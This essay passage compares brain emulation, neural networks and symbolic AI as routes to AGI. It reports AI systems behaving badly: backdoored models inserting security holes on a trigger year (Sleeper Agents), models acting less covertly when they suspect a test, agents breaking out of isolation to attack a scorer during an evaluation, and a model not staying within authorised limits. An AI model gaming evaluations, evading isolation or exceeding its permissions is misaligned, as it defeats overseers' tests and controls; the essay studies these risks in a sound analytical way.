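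Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how dangerous each side thinks the direct route to AGI is. Anyone who expects that route to end badly has a lot to gain from developing emulation first, even if doing so is risky. Eth doubts that even large efforts on AI safety would be sure to succeed, and he considers the arrival of emulation by far the smaller risk, so his conclusion follows. Someone who thinks ordinary engineering will probably produce a safe AGI could accept everything he says about uploads and still prefer to go straight to AGI, with one transition instead of two.

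### Faulty and edited copies

The case for emulation depends on the upload having the character of the original person. Tallinn worried about an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human.

Eth drew a J-shaped graph with a similar dip, plotting the expected safety of an AGI against its similarity to a human brain. Expected safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align. It rises steeply when a design is very close to a real brain, because the design then reproduces human values too. Since the rise comes so late, an emulation that is nearly right might be near the bottom of the dip. The curve summarises an argument and isn't based on measurements, so it can't show how accurate an emulation needs to be.

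Eth thinks minor errors in an emulation would be tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances. That is true of ability, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Character, though, seems to depend more on chemistry. Common antidepressants change how people respond emotionally, and lack of sleep disrupts how the brain stores memories. How connections strengthen and weaken over hours and days depends on molecules that a scan might easily miss.

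An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore talk sensibly and pass its first week of tests, then change over the following months. This weakens the claim that emulation is all-or-nothing. A working emulation probably has no gross faults, but its temperament or loyalty could still change slowly, and a safety team would most want to catch those changes.

Scanning destroys the brain, so testers could not compare the upload with the living original. They could instead give the volunteer thorough psychological tests before the scan, repeat them on the upload, and ask relatives whether it seems like the same person. They could also run one copy in isolation for several subjective years before giving any other copy a responsible job. That would still be far shorter than Salamon's 4,000 years, and no human mind has lasted more than a small fraction of that time.

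Deliberate changes are harder to defend. Salamon said the brain looks like spaghetti code, a program too tangled to modify safely, and warned that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Developers who don't understand the brain could still improve it by trial and error, making many altered copies, keeping those that score best on intelligence tests and repeating the process. Most alterations would do harm. The selected copies would be clever, but nothing in the procedure would preserve their compassion. Tallinn also raised the possibility of some advantage in giving up part of an upload's humanity.

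Eth expects uploads to avoid changes that would turn them into people they don't want to be. They could also leave long gaps between rounds of improvement to give the smarter copies time to look for unwanted changes in themselves. But this requires everyone with the technology to be patient, and a project racing against others would be tempted to skip the gaps.

### Giving a person that much power

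A perfect copy of a decent person might still become dangerous, because many people in history have behaved well only until they had power. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists several dangers in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). The first is that sociopaths, or people with other dangerous traits, could gain power through emulation.

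Eckersley explained why an upload could abuse power more easily than a human ruler. A billionaire who starts an organisation today will probably fail if he leads it badly. A rich upload could spend its money on hardware and fill the organisation with copies of itself, who would all want the same thing. With a thousand times the resources, it might be able to do a thousand times as much. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article about Hanson's book, also gives copying and fast thinking as the two reasons uploads might become very powerful. Human tyrants also depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, which a staff of copies would be much less likely to do.

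Supporters have two answers. The first is to select candidates carefully. Eth thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially at first, when the public would be arguing over whom to upload. The second is to upload many people at once, so that the trustworthy ones can restrain the rest. If 1% of the candidates who pass every test are still dangerous, uploading one candidate carries a 1% chance of putting a dangerous person in sole charge. A group of a thousand would almost certainly include some dangerous people, probably about ten, but they would face about 990 others.

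Having several uploads protects people only if each upload keeps roughly its original share of the hardware. If one of the ten can seize half the computers, it can make as many copies of itself as the other nine can make of themselves in total.

Early volunteers may also be unusual people. A procedure that destroys their brains and might not work would probably attract people with a high tolerance for risk, but the job calls for caution. Projects could instead scan the preserved brains of people who have already died, but then they could choose only among those who had arranged for preservation.

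Another worry is that an emulated human mind might be cruel. A machine indifferent to people might kill them because they are in the way, but it would have no particular wish to hurt them. Uploading could therefore make catastrophe less likely but the worst outcomes worse, so people mainly concerned about extreme suffering may rank emulation lower.

### Selection among copies

Even if the first uploads are kind and stable, the population may not stay that way, because some uploads will make more copies than others. A ruthless lineage that starts as 1% of the population and grows 10% faster than the rest each generation would make up about 54% after 50 generations, even if no individual upload changed its character.

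Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves. An employer could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy when it finished. Each copy would then work at its best, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. Most people would object to being deleted, but an upload might accept it if it sees a copy as a continuation of itself, or if it cares about a cause as a devoted soldier does.

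As copies of uploads became cheap, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for the computers they need to survive. Shulman expected this competition to fill an unregulated market with superorganisms, his term for groups of related uploads willing to give up their individual lives for shared aims.

The same methods would let the owners of a saved upload closely control its loyalty. They could test copies in staged situations and monitor their software directly to learn where the upload's loyalties lay. They could then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its loyalties. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one reliable person, and might even assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman thought such a government could use this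 power to ban weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, or to set up a permanent totalitarian state.

Shulman also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but brings retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would deter people who value their own lives, but a superorganism might see the losses as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, since it could rebuild the hardware and restore its members from storage.

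He also saw possible benefits. Two hostile states could send out joint inspection teams that included copies loyal to each side, watch everything the inspectors saw and reset them regularly to keep them from taking military secrets home. This might make a treaty against dangerous AI enforceable. It might also stop the open-ended competition that Bostrom feared in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In that competition, evolution would keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating what people care about.

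Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* disputes the economics. Hanson observes that successful organisms and firms enforce shared values on a small scale, but nations and species do so much less, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. If an employer keeps resetting every worker to one saved version, the workers can't build separate skills in different jobs, and there may be no known way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A competitor whose copies specialise would do better at each task. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman expects, because an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed.

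This is a good reply to the prediction that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. It is a weaker reply to the danger of a totalitarian state, because a dictator might accept a police force that is less inventive but never rebels. Shulman advised choosing, testing and training the first uploads very carefully, so that any superorganisms that formed would start from humane values.

### How people treat uploads

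Anders Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation and later examined the ethics of emulation in a paper, which the news article *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on. An accurate emulation of a person may be able to suffer, and if so its owners could do terrible things to it. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations might have rights and yet "have existences not worth experiencing". People could illegally copy an emulation, edit it or erase it instantly.

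Whether uploads deserve moral consideration bears on safety because many of the proposed safeguards would be appalling if used on a biological person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Avoiding both is hard with uploads. Salamon compared a system of carefully tested uploads in tightly controlled roles to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent people from building such a system.

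Mistreatment could also turn a safe upload into an unsafe one. An upload would inherit the human wish to stay alive and tendency to resent injustice. If it discovered that its employers had staged its experiences and deleted its copies, it might stop sharing their goals.

The usual reply is that a copy would remember consenting, because its original agreed to the arrangement before being copied. Some people might agree sincerely. In a 2009 survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. But a copy with an hour to live may feel differently about the arrangement than its original did. And if the law gives uploads the right to refuse deletion and resets, their makers would lose some of their best tools for keeping them trustworthy and would have to rely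 on laws and institutions, as people do with one another.

### Whether anyone can secure the computers

Laws against copying or enslaving an upload would offer little protection if criminals could break into the computer that runs it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that much of the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They wrote that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that power is easy to steal.

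Computing power would matter because an upload that takes over more computers can run more copies of itself. Weak security would also encourage violence. In 2015 Eckersley described groups of emulations that fear one another and each have a reason to attack first. If one break-in could delete or enslave a whole lineage, waiting to see whether a neighbour is friendly would be very risky.

The size of an emulation might help protect it from theft at first. A detailed emulation of a human brain might take up 3 petabytes. A thief would need about four weeks to copy it over a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second, and would then need a data centre to run it. This protection would weaken with faster connections and more compact models, and it would do little to stop an employee with access to the backups.

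Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably many scans would already exist by the time anyone could run one, so no single upload would be the only one.

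Their advice on openness also depends on security. Publishing the methods and software appears to make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They saw some reasons to expect good security, and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software.

Events in 2026 weaken the case for that recommendation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports break-ins that happened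 because Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluations. In these cases the attackers were programs running on a developer's own computers, as an upload would be.

These incidents show that isolation can fail at leading AI companies, but not that failure is inevitable. The same AI systems can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, and human emulation is probably far enough away that security could change a great deal before it arrives. But if a working emulation appeared under 2026 conditions, keeping the software closed would be the better choice by Eckersley and Sandberg's own test.

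## The case for neural networks

An upload would get its values from a person, and a symbolic system would get its goal from its programmers. A neural network ends up with whatever goals its training produces, and nobody can yet identify them by inspecting the weights. Supporters of neural networks mostly admit this, but argue that developers still have more ways to shape, test and correct a network than they would have with an upload or a symbolic system.

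Machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, a figure that Belrose later said excludes deliberate misuse. They mainly compare neural networks with living people, and some of the advantages they describe are smaller when the alternative is an upload or a symbolic program.

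### Adjusting the whole network

Developers can read every weight in a neural network and use backpropagation to calculate which way to move each one to make a chosen behaviour more or less likely. Parents and teachers, by contrast, can change a child's brain only through what the child experiences. They can't see how strong each connection is or calculate which ones to change to make the child more honest. Belrose and Pope therefore call networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes".

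Without backpropagation, developers training a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would have to change one weight at a time and rerun the network to learn how each weight affects the error on one example. A single training step would take 175 billion runs. Backpropagation calculates the effects of all the weights with about as much computation as three runs.

A symbolic program can also be inspected, but when it does something wrong, there is no general method for calculating which of its million rules to change. An uploaded brain would be software, so its operators could read its state and save copies, which makes it much less of a black box than a living brain. But neurons fire in sudden spikes, which makes it harder to calculate how changing each connection would affect the upload's behavior. Rewriting a person until they behave as desired also raises moral objections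 that few people have to modifying today's networks.

Belrose and Pope also think that training would tend to disrupt a secret plan. If part of a network is used to plot to kill its developers, that part isn't helping with the tasks that earn reward, so gradient descent can usually improve the score by repurposing it.

A small addition to the one-weight network from the start of the report shows how this can fail. Let the network output wx + vt, where t is 1 when some rare signal is present and 0 otherwise. If the right answer is y, the slope of the squared error with respect to v is

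2(wx + vt − y) · t

If the signal never appears in training, t and the slope are always 0, so gradient descent doesn't change v, however much harm v would do once the signal appeared. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but if each step removes 0.01% of v, about 37% of v remains after 10,000 steps. Large networks use the same weights for many purposes, so a harmful part is less likely than v to be left unchanged by gradient descent. Belrose and Pope rely on that tendency, but nobody has shown that it always holds.

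In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers trained it in deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce something similar.

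Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside the network. He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which is that gradient descent can change a network's behaviour even if the person running it doesn't understand how the network works.

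Pope is right about behaviour that developers can provoke and score. Soares's objection still applies to behaviour that nobody has thought to provoke, or that appears only when a system has real opportunities to cause harm. In those cases developers would need some understanding of the network, because they have no measured error that training could reduce.

Soares also thought that as researchers learned how networks think, they would probably find ways to make them more efficient, and therefore more capable, before they found out how to align them. They would then have to stop work on capabilities just as it became easier and cheaper. Emulation has a similar problem, since brain research may lead to neuromorphic AI first.

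The two sides may have meant different things by "white box". In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) suggested dropping the term and agreeing on two facts. The first is that a satisfying explanation of why a language model output "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the problem quickly. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

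### Learning values from human writing

By predicting vast amounts of human writing, a language model learns to use words like "carbon", "fair" and "betrayal" much as people do, so its developers don't have to define them. They can reward answers that people judge honest without first defining honesty. The designers of a diamond-making machine, by contrast, would have to tell it which parts of its model of the world are carbon atoms.

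This removes much of the difficulty of writing down a goal. Pope went further, arguing that networks can easily learn human values and use them to make decisions. He expects networks to be aligned well before any of them is capable of destroying civilisation alone. He also cited a comparison in which GPT-4 and people gave fairly similar answers to moral questions.

Soares replied that nobody had doubted that a capable AI would know what people want, but he doubted that it would care. A commenter made the same objection to the essay's evidence. Its examples were of networks evaluating moral questions and learning moral rules, which a network might do well without being motivated to act morally.

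Soares used evolution to explain how a trained system might know a goal without adopting it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but they ended up wanting things such as sex and sweet food, which used to go along with having surviving children. Once people were clever enough, they invented birth control and ice cream. On this view, a network that behaves well today is like a squirrel that isn't clever enough to invent birth control. We would expect it to behave well now whether or not it would continue to do so with more intelligence and more options.

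Pope considers this comparison almost worthless. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it directly. A language model does have concepts of what people want, and its developers can reward behaviour that fits them. They can also penalise the equivalent of eating ice cream when they see it, and they adjust the network itself, whereas evolution worked indirectly through genes that build a learning brain. These differences make the comparison a poor basis for predicting what a network will do, but they give no reason to expect its motives to stay the same when its circumstances change.

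Soares gives a hypothetical example that doesn't depend on evolution. Developers have a record of how the twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann thought in many situations, and they train an AI to think as he would. The AI might copy his thinking so well that it concludes, as he might have in its place, that it is plainly not human and that strangers are trying to use it for their own purposes. It would then ask what it really wants and how far that overlaps with what the strangers want. A mind that copied someone's patterns of thought but had different motives could reach different conclusions.

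An accurate emulation of von Neumann would have his motives as well as his way of thinking, though it might reach the same unsettling conclusion about its situation. A network trained on his words would have motives that fit the training data, but many different sets of motives may fit.

Belrose and Pope see the human brain as a reason for optimism about the safety of neural networks. Its reward system has to be simple enough for genes to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy, attachment to their children and a desire for revenge. Developers serve the same function when they train an AI, and they can use much more elaborate rewards.

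Byrnes agrees that the innate drives are probably simple. He guesses that the ones behind compassion would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but points out that nobody knows what those lines are. Rewards based on human ratings approximate the preferences of adults rather than these drives, and the two differ as an adult's sense of humour differs from whatever in the brain first makes a baby laugh. Such rewards might still work well, but not because the human reward system does.

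### Experiments on copies

Developers can restore a neural network to exactly the same state, change one thing and compare the results, whereas psychologists can't make someone forget an experiment and try it again. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once and include situations too dangerous or cruel to stage for a person. Experiments can show which of two training methods works better on the behaviours they measure.

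If n independent tests turn up no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n. Three million tests without a failure would put that limit at about one in a million. A system that handles a billion tasks a day might still fail up to 1,000 times a day, which would be tolerable if the failures were spelling mistakes but not if they were attempts to take over a data centre. The limit holds only if the system behaves the same way elsewhere as it does in tests.

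Jacob Cannell had this kind of testing in mind when he proposed to Soares a growing population of childlike AGIs. Soares's side wanted safety properties that would still hold if the system got more computing power. Cannell replied by asking whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations. He added that if the brain is efficient, successful AGI will probably resemble it, so a safety theory that claims to cover AGI in general should also cover artificial brains.

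The comparison with human populations is limited because no single person with bad character is powerful enough to kill everyone else, and the worry is that a single AGI might be. But Cannell's tests would start with systems too weak to do that.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposed that developers raise brain-like AIs in a simulated world, alongside other agents, and score each design on how much it helped the others. The world might resemble the Middle Ages or a fantasy novel. Its inhabitants would never hear of computers, so they would have no reason to suspect that someone was testing them.

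Soares expected that attempts to fool an AI about its situation would eventually fail, because real opportunities differ from fake ones in many ways that a clever system could check. Cannell proposes keeping the necessary knowledge out of the simulated world. That would be hard with a language model, which has been trained on text about computers, AI safety and quite possibly the tests themselves. A network can learn what a test of honesty looks like from the same human writing that gives it its concept of honesty, so two of the main arguments for neural networks are in tension.

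In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training examples, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they didn't. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

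Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the situations that it takes to be real, never misbehaves in a situation that it recognises as a test, and recognises a share d of its tests. The testers will measure a failure rate of

m(1 − d)

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 4%, which is close enough to raise the alarm. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.05% while the real rate is still 5%. Tests would still be informative at the level of recognition Apollo and OpenAI found. The increase in recognition is more worrying, especially since it came from training without anyone having to teach the model to recognise tests.

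An upload or a sufficiently capable symbolic planner might also behave better than usual if it suspected it was being tested. Symbolic AI would have an advantage only if its makers could find that suspicion, or the goal behind the good behaviour, in its stored facts and plans.

### Networks that keep learning

"Neural network" covers many kinds of system, and most of the evidence in Belrose and Pope's 2023 essay came from language models, whose weights developers usually freeze before release. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to be what he calls brain-like AGI, which would learn mainly from reward and keep changing its weights as it worked. He asked Belrose and Pope to disavow the essay in advance for that case, because people were already building such systems and might take it as reassurance.

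Several of the arguments for neural networks depend on frozen weights. A tester can reset a language model and repeat an experiment exactly. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so even reading a newspaper after the experiment would change its weights, and the old results might no longer apply. Controlling its inputs would also be less effective, because it could reach new conclusions just by thinking, as a person lying in bed can work out something important about string theory without any new information.

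Byrnes also gave a counterexample to the claim that training breaks up secret plans. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. He suspects this is because the brain revises desires using the difference between expected and actual reward, which is a cruder method than gradient descent.

Brain-like AGI would also have separate machinery for what it expects and what it wants. In a language model trained only to predict text, predicting that the next word is "a" and producing "a" are the same operation, so the model imitates people without any motive for doing so, whereas people imitate others because they want to. The safety of a system that imitates by default is therefore little evidence about the safety of one that imitates only when doing so serves its wants.

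Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She said it needs only a method that adjusts the network directly, which brain-like AGI would allow. Developers could test continued learning by letting copies of the AI learn in different environments. She acknowledged that continued learning is less stable, but said the instability would hurt abilities as well as alignment. Byrnes would need to show that it hurts alignment more, and in ways that developers would miss during testing.

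Her answer works for the first weeks or months of learning. It works less well for a system that learns for years from its own discoveries, because no test can cover everything it will learn. Developers also do much more reinforcement learning on long tasks than they did in 2023, so the leading language models now learn less purely by imitation and are somewhat closer to the kind of system Byrnes was worried about.

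### How trained models have behaved

Two events in 2026 count against the word "easy". One is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody wrote that aim into the agents. OpenAI had full access to their weights and still didn't prevent the attack.

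OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The experimental method worked as a safeguard here, because the tests exposed a fault and the company held the model back. It was less effective for building a model that respected its limits, since one of the world's most experienced developers had tried to do so and had not succeeded in time.

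Neither event shows that another kind of AGI would have done better. A symbolic planner with a high score as its goal might also attack the scorer, and an uploaded person might cheat as people do in exams. Neural networks are the only candidates with a track record, because no symbolic system or upload of comparable ability exists yet. That is partly why we know of their failures, which developers can study.

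### Using AI to correct AI

Researchers have begun using neural networks to help make language models safer. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton introduced an AI agent that finds safety failures in a language model and trains the model further to correct them, with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

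In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The agents repeatedly proposed training methods and data and tested the results on several safety benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on.

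According to Anthropic, whose Claude model did the research, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original safety score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would rise to 94 with the automated researchers and to 68 with the human ones. Anthropic credits repeated testing for the automated result. Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their performance.

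This is good evidence that experiments can improve a network's behaviour quickly, even without a theory of why it misbehaves. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on an AGI built from explicit rules, and few people would accept one on uploads. But the result covers only failures that people have already identified and learned to measure. The title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the qualifier "well-characterized", which matters because a benchmark for deception can't reward a method for removing a kind of deception that the benchmark never detects.

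Belrose and Pope argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on part of that problem by looking for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers at this task. People would be in roughly the weaker model's position if they had to train a system more capable than themselves.

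Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, explained in a response to the 2023 essay why people who accept much of its argument still worry about AI that surpasses human ability. He agreed that developers have better access to networks than to people, better control over their training and better ways of comparing methods. He also agreed that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects, and that an AI should have no difficulty imitating human moral judgements. He said he was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest people.

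Marks worried about much smarter systems that behave well in a laboratory and then enter the world, where they deal largely with one another and people can't follow most of what they do. Human raters can reward only what looks good to them. Once a system is clever enough to introduce errors that they miss, training may favour doing so, and this behaviour could emerge suddenly as models grow. Marks also suspected that people learn to care about others partly by growing up among others of similar ability, on whom they depend. AIs that spend their time with other AIs might learn to care about each other in the same way.

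Automated researchers could help people check such systems, but they may also introduce mistakes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects automated alignment research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pressure removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch and leaves the ones they are likely to miss. AI mistakes may also differ from human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Models that share weights and training data also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of serious errors, all three will miss only 0.1%. If the reviewers are three copies of one model with the same blind spots, together they may miss nearly 10%.

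The chain from one generation to the next also requires more than safeguards against harm. One commenter on the essay distinguished between making each new AI share the aims of the one before, in which case the argument works, and only keeping it from doing serious harm, through monitoring and other safeguards, while getting useful work out of it. These safeguards could be very valuable for a while, and automated researchers could do a great deal of safety work under them. But if every AI smarter than people were secretly waiting for a task that no one could check, the safeguards might hold for several generations without making the next AI any more trustworthy.

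## Whether people could understand the system

Developers would depend less on outside safeguards if they could look inside a network and read its aims. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky complained that people have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers in a modern network. He thought diagrams of where a layer focuses its attention don't help people tell whether the system was planning to kill them. He also expected a network's concepts to be so alien that people could not follow its thinking even if they could see it.

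This complaint favours symbolic AI only if a symbolic system of equal ability would be easier to understand. Several writers on AI safety doubt that it would.

### Taking away the labels

Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models look readable mainly because people have given their parts helpful names. His example is a small causal graph of the kind Judea Pearl uses. In it, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

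A program can use the graph to calculate probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a summer day the chance of rain is 10% and the chance that someone runs the sprinkler is 50%, independently, and that either one always wets the pavement and nothing else does. The chance of wet pavement is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.1/0.55, or about 18%.

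Now replace the names with random strings:

| Original name | New name |
| --- | --- |
| season | kv7 |
| rain | zub |
| sprinkler | qet |
| wet pavement | mol |
| slippery pavement | dar |

With kv7 set to its summer value, the program gives mol a probability of 55%, and gives zub 18% if mol is true. The numbers are the same because the program never used the English words. But someone who found this version without documentation could not tell that it was about the weather. As Wentworth noted, the same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

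Wentworth granted that causal graphs aren't meant to solve the problem of connecting names to the world, but he argued that interpretability consists of exactly that problem. Checking whether a node called "tree" really represents trees is the same job as looking for a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees, and the name doesn't help. He thought people might be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they already know what an unlabelled unit means.

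A label is more trustworthy when something outside the program fixes its meaning. In the prescription program, "amoxicillin" means amoxicillin because doctors type that word when they prescribe the drug. In a system that learns from sensors, the link between labels and the world is weaker. If the rain node gets its data from a gauge on the lawn that the sprinkler also fills, the node will represent water in the gauge, and its name will mislead anyone who reads the graph. Wentworth's argument is therefore weak against small hand-built systems but strong against systems that form their own concepts, as an AGI would have to.

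In a comment on the post, Byrnes agreed with its main point but thought the title was too strong. He compared how many unlabelled parts each method needs to solve the same problem. If a probabilistic program needs 5 and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the ratio is the same but people can understand neither. At one minute per part, a person would get through the 5,000-part network in about two working weeks, but the trillion-part program would take 1.9 million years.

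Byrnes expects a probabilistic program scaled up to AGI to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data, so the small, clear examples in textbooks are a poor guide to it. But size alone doesn't make a program unreadable. Game engines and epidemic simulators are too big for any one person to understand completely, but teams can maintain them because people wrote them in separate parts with known functions. Nobody knows how to make a learning program organize everything an AGI would need to know into parts like these.

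### Where the complexity comes from

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn defended neural networks more directly in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), first by comparing them to brains. A network's matrix operations are synchronous, meaning that every unit in a layer finishes before the next layer begins. A researcher can stop between layers, read every number, change one and run the rest again. Biological neurons fire at different times, and the timing matters, so a brain has no equivalent stopping point. Analogue hardware could be even harder to study, because just reading the strength of one connection might take a massive effort. 1a3orn concluded that synchronous matrix operations are by far the easiest to understand of all the known ways to build general intelligence.

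Symbolic AI is missing from this comparison because nobody has shown that it can produce general intelligence. The argument is good against emulation and neuromorphic AI, but it doesn't settle whether a successful symbolic system would be easier to understand.

1a3orn's other argument also applies to symbolic systems. Networks that learn from images develop detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Text can describe anything that exists, once existed or could not exist, so a model that predicts all kinds of text well must represent an enormous amount about the world. 1a3orn thought it obvious that no other kind of model, trained on all human text until it predicted as well as GPT-4, would be simpler.

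Nobody can test this until another kind of model predicts text that well. The world's complexity is also only part of why networks are hard to understand. An encyclopedia covers a complicated world too, but its editors separate subjects and define their terms. Gradient descent doesn't require a network to do either, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

1a3orn acknowledged that the lack of an easier alternative could be very bad news, since it doesn't make networks any more readable, but argued that giving up on them would be premature. 1a3orn compared this to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, calls the movements in the sky inscrutable and looks for an entirely different method. Kepler later used those tables to discover his laws.

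### Short programs that learn

Some people hope that a short, elegant program for intelligence would be easier to understand than a neural network. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth says he thinks someone could write a fairly short program, but he expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He describes his argument as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

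Part of the argument is that as a learner stored its knowledge more efficiently, that knowledge would look more and more random, as a file does when it is compressed. A program can shorten a file by using patterns in it. For example, a thousand letters that alternate between a and b shrink to "ab, 500 times". Once a file is as short as possible, no usable pattern remains, so it looks random to anyone without the program that unpacks it.

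Wyeth also cites a theorem by Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg considered infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and it learns the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

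K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. In other words, the predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex sequences in the set.

The proof builds a sequence by always choosing the opposite of the predictor's next guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last symbol. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1. The next symbol is 0, so it guesses 0. The predictor gets every symbol of the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong. A program that prints such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

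Results in Legg's own paper weaken the claim, made by some LessWrong commenters, that the theorem proves capable AI must be inscrutable. Simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, because it makes no mistakes once the zeros begin.

Legg also proved that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence that is feasible to compute, meaning that some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The individual sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute, so an AGI would have little need to predict them.

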